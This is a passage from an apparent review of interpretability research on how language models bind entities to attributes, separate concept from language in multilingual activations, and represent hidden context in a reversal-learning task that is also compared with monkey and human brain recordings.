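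With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position. Where the positional mechanism was weak, the model relied on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Which of them mattered more depended on where the requested word stood in its group. In "Tim loves tea", the activation for "Tim" can't include "tea", which comes later. A model asked who loves tea therefore can't search for a name with "tea" attached, and relies on a pointer to "Tim" stored at "tea".

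Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote a simple formula for the model's answers. It adds a bell curve centred on the position to a spike for each of the other two mechanisms. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, it scored 0.95 on Gemma 2 2B. A formula that always picks the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 for treating all groups as equally likely. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so position matters more than the 0.44 suggests.

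The blurring would be expected if the labels lie along a line of limited length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is 12 times as long as the standard deviation of the activations around each label, and that the model picks the nearest label. It then almost never confuses three evenly spaced labels. With 20, it picks the right one 25% of the time in the middle and 62% of the time at either end, where a label has neighbours on only one side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that activations from middle groups overlapped, and overlapped more as the list grew.

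Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many entity-attribute pairs it took for recall to fall halfway to chance in 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The number ranged from 3 to at least 24, the longest list they could test. Size alone didn't determine it. Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters all reached that point at 3 to 6 pairs, while Qwen2.5-3B made it to the test limit of 24.

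They also tried to predict which individual questions a model would get wrong. A pair's place in the list was a useful predictor in all seven models, with scores of 0.59 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the overlap between the entities' activations as a predictor raised the score by at most 0.005. This is evidence against the idea that models fail because similar names interfere with each other. It is weaker evidence on whether crowding among the labels causes errors, since the word itself probably outweighs the label in an entity's whole activation.

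A reusable label added to each word is therefore a good description of how models handle short lists. In long lists, the labels become less distinct and models rely more on the words themselves. An attribute's activation must then also encode the name of its entity. That name could be another term in the sum, but it has to differ for every entity, so it can't be reused as a label can.

### Two pairs on one token

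Additive labels should fail when two pairs share one token. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Slot Machines* with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, and then asked what one of them prepares or consumes. "Food" and "drinks" are each linked to Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming. If each activation simply added up the codes for these four, the two tokens would have the same sum, and the binding problem would reappear inside a single token.

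Most models did badly on the hard sentences, although most were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. On the hard sentences, Qwen3-32B was barely above chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B regularly gave wrong answers. A model that stored only one of the two links on each token and guessed the other would score 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, but only their developers can inspect their activations to find out how.

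A token can hold information about two entities if the two kinds of information have separate directions. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a four-sentence description that implied a trait such as bravery. They trained probes to read the traits of all the characters so far from the activation at the end of each sentence. One set of probe weights specialized in the character being described, and another in the previous character. The two sets were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11). The patterns of similarity between traits also differed between the two sets, with a correlation of 0.34. These patterns would match perfectly if the code for the previous character were a rotated copy of the code for the current one.

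A parallelism score for "brave" would therefore depend on the contexts compared. Offsets for the current character could be parallel to one another but almost perpendicular to the offsets for the previous character.

The model used the information about the previous character for only some questions. Changing it affected the model's answers about who came after Alice and whether two neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. It had virtually no effect on the model's answers about whether the list contained anyone tall or what the tall character's name was, although a probe could read the answer from that information.

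### How binding develops in training

Models seem to learn position-based shortcuts before they learn to follow links. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs with assignments such as k = 2, j = k and w = j. The model had to give the value of one variable, up to four steps down a chain. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer should be a number, and accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model learned to choose the number in the first or second line, where the chains often began. Later it learned to follow the chains and reached 99.9%.

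The finished model still used the shortcut. Wu and colleagues replaced activations layer by layer to trace how the number reached the answer. When the number was in the program's first line, it usually went straight to the final token in an early layer. In other programs, it mostly moved along the chain from variable to variable.

More pairs also take longer to learn. When Ravulapalli and Chadha trained small transformers directly on lists of pairs, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the typical training time of successful runs by four to six.

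Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether abstract labels come from the architecture or from the data. They trained small networks on sequences of two entity–attribute pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of words. They averaged the activations at the query separately for queries about the first pair and queries about the second, and used the difference between the averages to switch the label. They estimated this difference from half of the entities and tested it on the other half, so the switch could succeed only if the label didn't depend on the entity.

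The switch produced the other pair's attribute in 100% of cases when any token could be an entity or an attribute. The rate was 44% when each token had a fixed role in training, and 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens. A network without attention, which receives all the tokens at once, also reached 100%. The variety of the data seems to matter more than the architecture.

In a related task, networks learned to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, and some reached high accuracy without an abstract code. When each token always filled the same role in training, the networks were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same kind, but the intervention almost never worked. With a vocabulary of 50, a network with 86 million parameters reached 95% accuracy without an abstract code and developed one only after about 6.5 times as much training. A network with 0.5 million parameters developed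 one as soon as it solved the task, perhaps because it was too small to solve it any other way.

Li and Webb interpret their results on pairs as evidence of binding IDs, but they intervene only at the query. The intervention shows that the network computes whether the query matches the first or second entity, which almost any solution to the task requires. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network without attention puts matching labels on entities and attributes. Because the experiment uses only two pairs, always in the same two places, it also can't distinguish an abstract label from a code for order.

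## Language and meaning in multilingual models

A code for a language could attach to any word, just as a binding label can attach to any word in a prompt. In a factorized code, the activation for "chien" would be a code for the concept "dog" plus a code for French, and moving from English to French would shift the activation by the same vector for every word. In the four-word example, this shift was along e₂, and only the interaction made it differ between "king" and "queen".

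### One cloud of activations per language

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022), Chang, Tu and Bergen looked for this step between whole languages, before anyone had measured it word by word on a large scale. They studied XLM-R, a model trained to fill in masked words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they computed the mean activation over 262,000 tokens and found the directions in which the activations varied most around it. Across languages, these directions spanned a median of 335 of the model's 768 dimensions.

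They then projected one language's activations onto another language's subspace and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The predictions became much worse when the subspace passed through the other language's mean, but only moderately worse in the middle layers when they first shifted it to the original language's mean. A direct comparison of the subspaces gave a consistent result. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages' subspaces, once centred, was no larger than the difference made by either rotating one of them by five degrees or stretching its axes by a factor of 1.6.

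The languages therefore differ mainly in their mean activations. Adding the French mean minus the English mean to English activations makes the model predict more French tokens. Chang and colleagues got the largest effect by also setting the activation to the target language's mean in every direction outside that language's subspace. Averaged over languages and layers, this raised the share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowered the share in the original language's vocabulary from 75% to 21%.

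These results compare whole clouds of activations rather than individual words. An English cloud and a French cloud can have the same axes and spread even if "dog" and "chien" occupy unrelated positions in them, and a token can be French without being the right French token. Nouns, verbs and adjectives formed the same clusters in every language along shared axes, although XLM-R's input doesn't mark parts of speech. This is some evidence that the positions correspond across languages, but a proper test needs translated words.

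### Concept and language in 135 languages

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, ran such a test on the encoder of a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating between 200 languages. The encoder reads the source sentence, and the rest of the model translates the encoder's output into any target language, so training favours a representation that depends little on the source language.

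The words express 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a standard vocabulary of basic notions such as "water", "night" and "eat", in 135 languages. That gives 13,635 activations from the encoder's last layer. Mathewson splits them with the same subtraction of averages that separates a word from its grammatical class:

activation(c, l) = mean + concept(c) + language(l) + remainder(c, l)

The remainder is the interaction. The table shows each term's share of the variation for words on their own and inside an English sentence. The last two columns are calculated from these shares using the formula for noun–verb offsets.

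| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder | Expected cosine between language offsets | Expected cosine between concept offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% | 0.11 | 0.67 |

For words on their own, concept and language together account for about 70% of the variation. The step from "dog" to "chien" should have a cosine of about 0.46 with the step from "water" to "eau", higher than any value for nouns and verbs in Pythia and BabyLM. The step from "dog" to "water" in French should have a cosine of about 0.60 with the same step in another language. Both kinds of step therefore have a shared direction, but a large part of each depends on the particular combination of concept and language.

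Each concept has only one activation per language, so Mathewson could not separate a real interaction from noise by splitting the data, as Houghton and colleagues did. Some of the remainder comes from imperfect translation, since the English words "bark" and "lie" each cover two meanings that other languages express with different words. But it also has structure, as a language that displaced "man" from its expected position tended to displace "woman" in a similar direction. The average cosine between remainders was 0.17 for 15 related pairs of words in the English sentence, 0.35 for "man" and "woman", and about zero for seven unrelated pairs. Part of the language-specific code is therefore shared by words with related meanings.

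The language terms also occupy fewer dimensions than the concept terms. Their participation ratio was 13.3 for words on their own, compared with 38.7 for the concept terms.

Findings from NLLB-200 may not apply to ordinary language models, because its input includes a tag that names the source language. Some of the language term may come from that tag, whereas an ordinary language model has to infer the language from the text.

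### Centring and the carrier sentence

To measure how well the activations group by concept, Mathewson divides the average cosine distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. A ratio near 1 means "dog" is no closer to "chien" than to "water". The ratio for words on their own was 1.15, compared with 1.01 when Mathewson shuffled the concept labels within each language. Subtracting each language's mean raised the ratio from 1.15 to 2.46.

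Subtracting a single overall mean from every activation, which only corrects for anisotropy, raised the ratio to 1.76 and accounts for nearly half of this gain. The rest comes from the language terms. Shared spelling doesn't explain it, because the centred ratio was 2.60 for pairs of languages with different scripts.

The other set of activations came from an English carrier sentence, "I saw a ___ near the river", with the blank filled in with a word from each language. The ratio was 2.25 before centring and 2.69 after. Someone who used only these activations would conclude that the encoder represents meaning almost independently of language.

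Much of that independence comes from the sentence. Attention copies information from the surrounding tokens into the word's activation, and those tokens are the same English words in all 135 cases. The activations for "chien" and "perro" therefore include the same context, which draws the language means together. Relative to the concept term, the language term shrinks about tenfold. The sentence also biases the results toward some concepts, because "dog" fits the blank and "we" does not. That bias seems small, since the ranking of concepts by how well they aligned across languages was similar for words on their own (rank correlation 0.87).

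Shared tokens in prompts can also make a language model's activations look similar across languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared last-token activations for the same factual question in different languages. Every question ended with a translation of "The answer is:". In Llama 2 the colon is usually a token of its own, and the cosines between languages were high even in the early layers. The exceptions were English paired with Chinese and with Japanese, which use a different colon character. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared questions about different facts. In layers 12 to 28, activations for the same fact in two languages were more similar than activations for two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, and the shared colon can't explain that difference.

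Subtracting one word from another in the same language cancels the language term, so the resulting offset cannot show whether a language direction exists. Agreement between these offsets across languages is also less informative than it looks. For 22 pairs of concepts, Mathewson found an average cosine of 0.84 between the offset in one language and the average offset over all languages. Squared, that is about 0.7, close to the 0.67 that the variance shares predict. But unrelated pairs such as "tree" and "red" scored 0.86, while related pairs such as "man" and "woman" scored 0.82. The score mostly reflects the distance between the two concepts, because a remainder of a given size changes the direction of a long offset less than that of a short one.

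### Adding a language vector

The language term in Mathewson's decomposition can also steer a model's output language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes the term from translated texts by subtracting the average activation over all languages from each language's average, then adds it to a model's activations to make the model write in that language. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), language vectors computed from one set of maths problems improved answers on another set nearly as much as vectors computed from that second set, and a vector for one language also helped with closely related languages.

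The codes for different languages are related, however. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that languages in the same family, such as the Romance languages, have similar vectors, and that all families share some component. According to *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025), part of the language code lies on a small set of individual coordinates. Overwriting those coordinates at one layer changed the output language but kept the meaning.

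How cleanly a model separates language from concept may depend on its size. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures of coloured shapes, replacing the output of 16 attention heads with their output for a question in another language about another picture. The answer kept its original concept but switched to the new language in 95% of cases in a model with 8 billion parameters and in 93% with 4 billion. With 2 billion, this happened in only 24% of cases, and in 56% the model copied the word from the other answer, so both the concept and the language changed.

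An older result seems to contradict the idea that a language vector leaves the concept in place. In *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (2023), Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald trained linear classifiers to distinguish two languages in the last layer of XLM-R and of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT. They then pushed the activation of a masked word across the classifier's boundary. If this preserves the concept, a push towards Spanish in "I ate a ___" should favour "cereza" (cherry) over unrelated Spanish words. In mBERT, the probability of the correct translation rose in 98% of cases, but so did the probability of a random word from the same language, such as "lápiz" (pencil). In XLM-R, both rose in 92% of cases. They conclude that the push makes words of the target language more likely in general, with no special boost to the translation.

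An additive code predicts this, though. By the formula for log odds, the odds of "cereza" against "lápiz" depend on the offset between the two Spanish words, and a vector that changes only the language does not change those odds. The probabilities of both words should rise by the same factor. The informative comparison is whether "cereza" ends up more probable than "lápiz", not whether its probability rises more.

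The evidence is mixed on whether a model's activations can be shifted from one language to another while keeping their meaning. When Srinivasan and colleagues pushed a sentence about a wandering cat towards Spanish, the most likely words included "la", "del" and "más", which are common in Spanish but unrelated to the "house" and "friend" that the model had predicted in English. Yet in 2020 Gonen and others had obtained word translations from mBERT by subtracting the mean vector of one language and adding that of another. The layer may matter, because by the last layer an activation has to favour particular English words, which may leave little language-neutral meaning for a Spanish vector to combine with.

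### How English the shared space is

If languages share a representation of each concept in a multilingual model, that representation could be neutral between languages or it could be the English one. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that it is the English one. They decoded the middle layers with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembeddings, as if it came from the last layer, to find the highest-scoring words. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the middle layers decoded to "water" before the model produced "eau". Grammatical words such as "du" did not first appear in English.

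The share of words that did so varied by model. For Mandarin text, it was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model with the most languages in its training data.

The logit lens can exaggerate this. It can only return words, so it would show a language-neutral representation of water as whichever word for water has the closest unembedding. In a model trained mostly on English, that is likely to be the English word. Wang and colleagues found that English dominated the words decoded from the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, whose training data is about 90% English. In BLOOM, whose training data is 31% English, the decoded words were a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages written in the Latin alphabet.

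Steering gives better evidence because it changes the output. Schut and colleagues built vectors for 72 topics, such as "animal", from sentences in five languages, and added them while the models wrote in one of those languages. A trial succeeded if the output contained the target word and stayed coherent. English vectors worked best overall, even better than vectors from the output language. If the models represented a topic the same way in every language, the language a vector came from should have made little difference.

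This could be reconciled with a shared code if each language's version of a concept is the common code plus a remainder, and the remainder is smallest for the language the model knows best. An English vector would then be the cleanest estimate of the common direction. Mathewson's results on NLLB-200 fit this explanation. The 40 languages with the most training data were closer to the others than the remaining 95 were, with an average cosine distance of 0.24 against 0.30, and their offsets agreed better with the average offset (0.89 against 0.80). Schut and colleagues also found that vectors for the same topic had fairly high cosines across languages, and that adding a language vector made them more alike, as expected if the code is additive.

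They also tested the sum directly by blending a model's activation for "the capital of Canada" with its activation for the same phrase in Dutch. If each activation is a code for Ottawa plus a code for a language, the blend should still give Ottawa. Accuracy along the blend generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages, and Llama 3.1 leaned towards answering in English. But this is weak evidence for the decomposition, because at the last layer, if two activations both give "Ottawa" a higher score than every other word, so does any point on the line between them, whatever else the activations contain.

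### Concepts shift with the second language

A concept's code in the decomposition is an average over languages, so it could change if the model learned different ones. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this by training 40 models of 310 million parameters that differed only in their data and random seeds. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, in each model. For example, learning a second language might move "wedding dress" towards red or white.

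In all 32 comparisons, bilingual models differed more from English-only models than English-only models with different seeds differed from each other. This extra difference remained in the strictest comparison, where both models were trained on the same amount of English from different documents. It was close to zero in the token embeddings and largest in the middle layers. Different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions.

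Mukherjee and colleagues aligned each pair of models with a rotation before comparing them, but this cannot affect their main measure, which uses only dot products within each model. Two ways of fitting the rotation gave identical results. The size of the effect depends on the measure. The excess along the 50 contrasts averaged 0.386 in the contextual activations and 0.014 in the embeddings. But for the overlap between a concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the excess was 0.015 in the contextual activations and 0.029 in the embeddings. The second language seems to move concepts along particular axes more than it changes which concepts are close together.

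Each bilingual condition also had only one seed, and the researchers didn't test whether the outputs changed. Still, the result suggests that when a model uses one representation for "wedding dress" in two languages, that representation may be a compromise between them.

### Facts that do not cross languages

A shared space should let a model learn a fact in one language and output it in another, but models often fail at this. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) studied this failure in transformers with about 2 million parameters. The training texts gave the cities and years in which invented people were born and died. Each of the two "languages" was a set of sentence templates with its own vocabulary, while names, cities and years were the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one.

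The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% and could differ by type of fact. One model transferred every birth and death year but often got the cities wrong.

Two properties of the data determined how well facts learned in one language transferred to the other. The first is how well the language predicts the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, so early in training a model can lower its error by guessing from the language. When Blum and colleagues added facts that made every answer equally common in both languages, transfer improved, although they had not increased the number of facts stated in both. The second is how easy the language is to detect. In models that read one character at a time, writing one language in capitals made transfer worse. When the language predicted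 the answer or was easy to detect, the model learned to separate the languages before it learned the facts, and its activations for the same fact in the two languages stayed apart.

Blum and colleagues measure this by dividing the average cosine between the two languages' versions of a fact by the average cosine among versions in one language. This score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. But they do not centre the activations, so the score would also be low if the languages differed by one constant vector, as in Mathewson's decomposition, and such a difference need not block transfer. Recomputing the score after subtracting each language's mean would show whether the failing models have an interaction between language and fact.

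Large models can also fail after reaching the right answer. Wang and colleagues asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. From about layer 28 of 32, the activations change from a form shared by all languages to one specific to the output language, and many errors arise there. Bypassing the final layers with a linear shortcut improved accuracy and agreement between languages. Modelling activations as the sum of a concept component and a language component may therefore work better for the middle layers than for the final ones.

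### When the shared space appears

Checkpoints saved during training show how early concepts become shared across several languages. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) examined 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a European model trained on 4 trillion tokens. About half of the tokens were English for most of the training.

Their method takes a concept's activations from prompts in some languages and inserts them into a prompt in others. They gave the model prompts that translate "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and averaged the activations at the last token of the word. They then gave it a prompt that translates "skirt" from Estonian to French, and replaced the activation of the Estonian word with that average from a middle layer onwards. If the model answers "moulin", French for "mill", the average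 represents the concept in a form the model can express in French. In the main test, they averaged only over language pairs that excluded English and both languages of the receiving prompt. For a French-to-English prompt, this left 42 pairs.

Transplanting an activation averaged over languages tests the concept term directly, because averaging cancels most of the language terms. The transplant worked from early in training, and for most language pairs it produced the correct word for the source concept at least as often as an ordinary translation prompt did. Gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, which has the smallest share of the training data. The transplant does not show that one activation holds a sum of concept and language, because the rest of the prompt specifies the output language.

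Averaging activations across languages also removes ambiguities that depend on the combination of a concept and a language, which a sum of separate concept and language parts leaves out. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", so an ordinary prompt could produce "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". With the averaged activations transplanted, the model chose "attorney", since the other languages don't share the ambiguity. Native speakers who checked the outputs found that some of the apparent gains in translation came from resolving such ambiguities.

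Körner and colleagues also compared this average with activations from prompts that only copy an English word. The English activations were at first the better source when the output was in English. When the output was in Chinese or Russian, the average of the other languages did as well or better, which is evidence against a purely English space in EuroLLM.

In OLMo-2 7B, by contrast, whose training data is English apart from text included by accident, the English activations were generally a better source than the multilingual average, especially early in training, though the average improved as training continued. In Apertus 8B, which has data in 1,811 languages, the transplant already worked at the first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, so its checkpoints show more of how the space forms. In the last tenth of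 its training, EuroLLM received texts translated between many languages instead of mostly to and from English, and ordinary translation improved most for languages with less data, such as Finnish and Estonian.

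## The same reversal-learning task in monkeys, people and language models

Experiments on multilingual models show that a model can reuse one code for a concept across languages, but they don't measure how many other distinctions the same activations support. Neuroscientists measure both together, and one reversal-learning task now allows a fairly direct comparison between brains and language models. Bernardi and colleagues designed the task for monkeys, a second group adapted it for epilepsy patients, and Zeng and Wang rewrote it as text for language models.

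### Two hidden contexts

On each trial, the participant sees one of four stimuli, chooses between two responses and learns the outcome. Each stimulus has one correct response, which earns either a larger or a smaller reward. There are two sets of rules, called contexts. After a block of trials the context changes without warning, and the correct response to every stimulus reverses. Nothing on the screen indicates which context is active, so participants can work it out only from the outcomes. Here is a possible set of rules, using made-up words as stimuli:

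| Stimulus | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| baf | left, $25 | right, $25 |
| zir | left, $5 | right, $5 |
| teq | right, $25 | left, $5 |
| dru | right, $5 | left, $25 |

The table has eight conditions, one for each combination of context, response and outcome. Three of their 35 balanced dichotomies are context, response and outcome. A fourth, the stimulus pair, separates "baf" and "zir", which always share a response, from "teq" and "dru".

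Suppose the context has just changed, and a participant answers "left" to "baf", as before, and earns nothing. A participant who has learned four separate associations will still answer "left" to "zir", and will make one error on each stimulus. A participant who knows that the rules change together will answer "right" to "zir" the first time it appears. Correct answers to stimuli not yet seen since the switch are therefore the behavioural sign of inference.

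The rules also limit which codes can solve the task. If s is the stimulus pair and c the context, each equal to ±1, the correct response is s·c, the XOR grouping from the four-word example. If a representation is only the sum of a stimulus part and a context part, no flat cut can separate the "left" conditions from the "right" ones, and the best cut classifies six of the eight conditions correctly. A network with a linear readout therefore needs an interaction between stimulus and context. A code with separate axes for context and response makes the response easy to read but needs an interaction to represent the stimulus pair. Whether a code counts as factorized in this task therefore depends on which variables one starts from.

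### Monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to hold down a button while a fractal image appeared, then either release it or keep holding, depending on the image and the context. Two of the four images led to a juice reward. Each context lasted 50 to 70 trials. On the first image after the context switched, the monkeys did worse than chance because they were still following the old rules. The first time each of the other three images appeared, they did better than chance, and they soon returned to about 90% correct.

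The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They analysed neurons from different sessions as one population.

Their first analysis covered the 900 milliseconds before neurons could respond to a new image, and grouped the trials by the conditions of the previous trial. A classifier could decode most of the 35 dichotomies in all three areas, but very few had a CCGP above the range for randomly placed conditions. Context and reward were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although a classifier could decode it there. The parallelism scores showed the same pattern. The result for context is the most striking because context is never visible. Trials in the same context have nothing in common except that they tend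 to follow one another.

Once the image appeared, reward and action for the current trial became abstract in all three areas. Context remained abstract in the hippocampus, but was only weakly abstract in the anterior cingulate and at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Some loss of a separate context code is to be expected at this stage, because the monkey has to combine the image with the context to choose an action.

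The shattering dimensionality (SD) was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate before the image, and 0.88 to 0.89 in all three afterwards. Every value was well above that of a factorized code with the same CCGP for context, reward and action. If a code places the eight conditions at the corners of a box, a plane can fully separate only seven of the 35 dichotomies. It gets at most seven of the eight conditions right for 24 others, and at most six for the remaining four. The SD of such a code therefore can't exceed 0.886 even without noise, and the noisy recordings reached or came close to this limit.

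The geometry was also related to the monkeys' performance. Before trials they got wrong, the CCGP for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas. These drops were not significant, but in the two prefrontal areas they were nearly as large as the drops in CCGP, and the decoding estimates were about three times as uncertain. The results are therefore only weak evidence that errors come from a disrupted format rather than from missing information.

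An abstract context code isn't necessary for inference either. Bernardi and colleagues point out that an animal could instead memorize a large table of trial sequences and look up the right response. They also began recording only after the monkeys had mastered the task, so they could not observe whether the geometry appeared when the animals learned to infer.

### Patients who did and did not infer

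Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, made that comparison in people. The 17 participants had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their epileptic seizures. On each trial, they saw a photograph, such as a face or a piece of fruit, pressed a left or right button, and earned 25 or 5 cents if they were correct. Blocks lasted 15 to 32 trials. None of them had done the task before, and they were told only that correct answers might occasionally change.

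Of 36 usable sessions, 22 showed inference and 14 did not. Patients in both groups had learned the rules by the end of each block, and the main results held when Courellis matched the groups on accuracy at that point. The groups therefore differed mainly in how patients responded just after a switch.

They also differed in the hippocampus, where the researchers recorded 494 neurons. In sessions without inference, a classifier could not decode context from the eight conditions, and its CCGP was at chance. In sessions with inference, context and stimulus pair were both decodable and abstract. The SD rose from 0.57 to 0.62. Part of this increase came from parity, the dichotomy that depends on the product of context, response and outcome and so needs the strongest interaction. The hippocampal code thus became both more abstract and more flexible. The SD values are far below those in monkeys,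 but SD depends on the number of neurons and on noise, so the gap does not measure how the two species differ.

Neural activity carried some information about context even when patients failed to infer. For individual photographs, a classifier could often decode which context was active, with an average accuracy of 0.63 in sessions without inference and 0.67 in sessions with it, which is not a significant difference. But without inference, a classifier trained on one photograph did not transfer to others, and the context offsets of different photographs were mostly no more parallel than chance. In sessions with inference, the context offsets were more parallel, and so were the offsets between photographs across contexts, although the photographs were about equally easy to decode in both kinds of session. Neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which processes what an object looks like, encoded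 the photographs strongly but showed no such change.

Courellis traced the change to the firing of single neurons. In sessions with inference, hippocampal neurons fired less, averaging 1.36 spikes per second instead of 3.37, and most groups of conditions moved closer together. The average distance between the two sides of a dichotomy fell from 5.77 to 4.17, but the distance between the two contexts rose from 4.3 to 5.0. Individual neurons also responded to context more consistently, so a neuron that fired more in context 2 for one photograph tended to do so for the others. Excluding a few sessions with unusually high firing rates reduced the drop in firing from 60% to 32%, but the geometric results were the same.

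In sessions where patients showed inference, context could be decoded on correct trials but much less well on error trials, where its offsets were also no longer reliably parallel. On error trials, the context code was already missing before the photograph appeared.

After the first session, an experimenter told every patient which kinds of photographs changed together. Three patients had already inferred in that session. Five who had not did so in the next session, about four minutes later, and an abstract context code appeared in their hippocampus. The other four still did not infer, and no context code appeared. Hearing the explanation was therefore not enough to produce the code. The comparison can't show that the geometry caused the inference, because the groups are small and were defined by the patients' own performance.

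After the stimulus appeared, the monkeys' hippocampus was organized by context, action and reward, while the patients' was organized by context and stimulus pair. Courellis notes that, because of the XOR relation between stimulus pair and response, a high CCGP for either one forces the CCGP for the other below chance. The patients may have relied on the stimulus because the human hippocampus responds strongly to familiar kinds of objects, whereas the monkeys saw fractals. Context was also abstract in fewer brain areas in the patients. Outside the hippocampus, it was abstract only in the anterior cingulate, where the effect was weaker and present only between trials. The monkeys' long training may explain this difference.

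### A version in text

Zeng and Wang wrote each trial as a line with a stimulus, a response and an outcome, such as "baf left $25". The model receives all the previous lines and the current stimulus, and its answer is whichever of "left" and "right" has the higher score. They used new made-up words in each session so that a model could not rely on what a word means. They ran 30 sessions of up to 320 trials on each of 11 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

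As in the study of patients, a session counted as "inference present" if answers to the second new stimulus after each switch were correct significantly more often than chance. The open models met this criterion in 16.2% of sessions, and the rate rose steeply with size (r = 0.83 between the rate and log parameter count). Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met it more often, and people recruited online met it most often.

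This test misses many sessions in which a model infers some of the time. With 12 switches, a session needs ten correct answers to pass, so a model that is right 70% of the time would pass in only a quarter of its sessions. The "inference absent" label therefore includes sessions with partial success. Zeng and Wang also emphasize that people and models have similar accuracy curves in the sessions that passed, with accuracy recovering sharply on the second new stimulus. But they used the answers to that stimulus to select the sessions, which produces part of the recovery.

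The comparison with people is also uneven because the researchers excluded the 17 of 58 people whose accuracy was below 80%, while the models only had to do better than chance just before each switch. Someone who relearned every stimulus separately would make at least four errors in an average block of 23 or 24 trials, for an accuracy of at most about 83%. One more error per block would put them below 80%, so the cut-off probably removed many people who did not infer.

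### Geometry in Llama and Qwen

In each trial, the researchers sampled activations at the last token before the current stimulus (the baseline) and at the token just before the model's answer (the stimulus stage). They joined the activations of all layers except the first and last into one vector, scaled it to length 1 and kept the principal components that explained 95% of the variance. Then they grouped the correct trials into the eight conditions and drew 15 trials from each.

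They computed CCGP with the same 3/1 hold-out as for the monkeys, training on three conditions from each side of a dichotomy and testing on the remaining pair. Separately, they trained a classifier for context on some stimuli and tested it on others. The table gives the scores for context in both analyses, and for stimulus identity across contexts.

| Variable and analysis | Session type | Decoding | CCGP | PS |
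|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, baseline, 3/1 hold-out | Without inference | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.598 |
| | With inference | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.702 |
| Context, stimulus stage, 3/1 hold-out | Without inference | 0.728 | 0.576 | 0.468 |
| | With inference | 0.861 | 0.666 | 0.549 |
| Context, stimulus stage, between stimuli | Without inference | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.407 |
| | With inference | 0.862 | 0.850 | 0.495 |
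| Stimulus identity, between contexts | Without inference | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.966 |
| | With inference | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.954 |

Context was more abstract in sessions with inference than in sessions without it, while stimulus identity was at ceiling in both. The context effect was strongest in the upper third of the layers, where the CCGP between stimuli rose from 0.814 to 0.916 and the parallelism score (PS) from 0.451 to 0.534.

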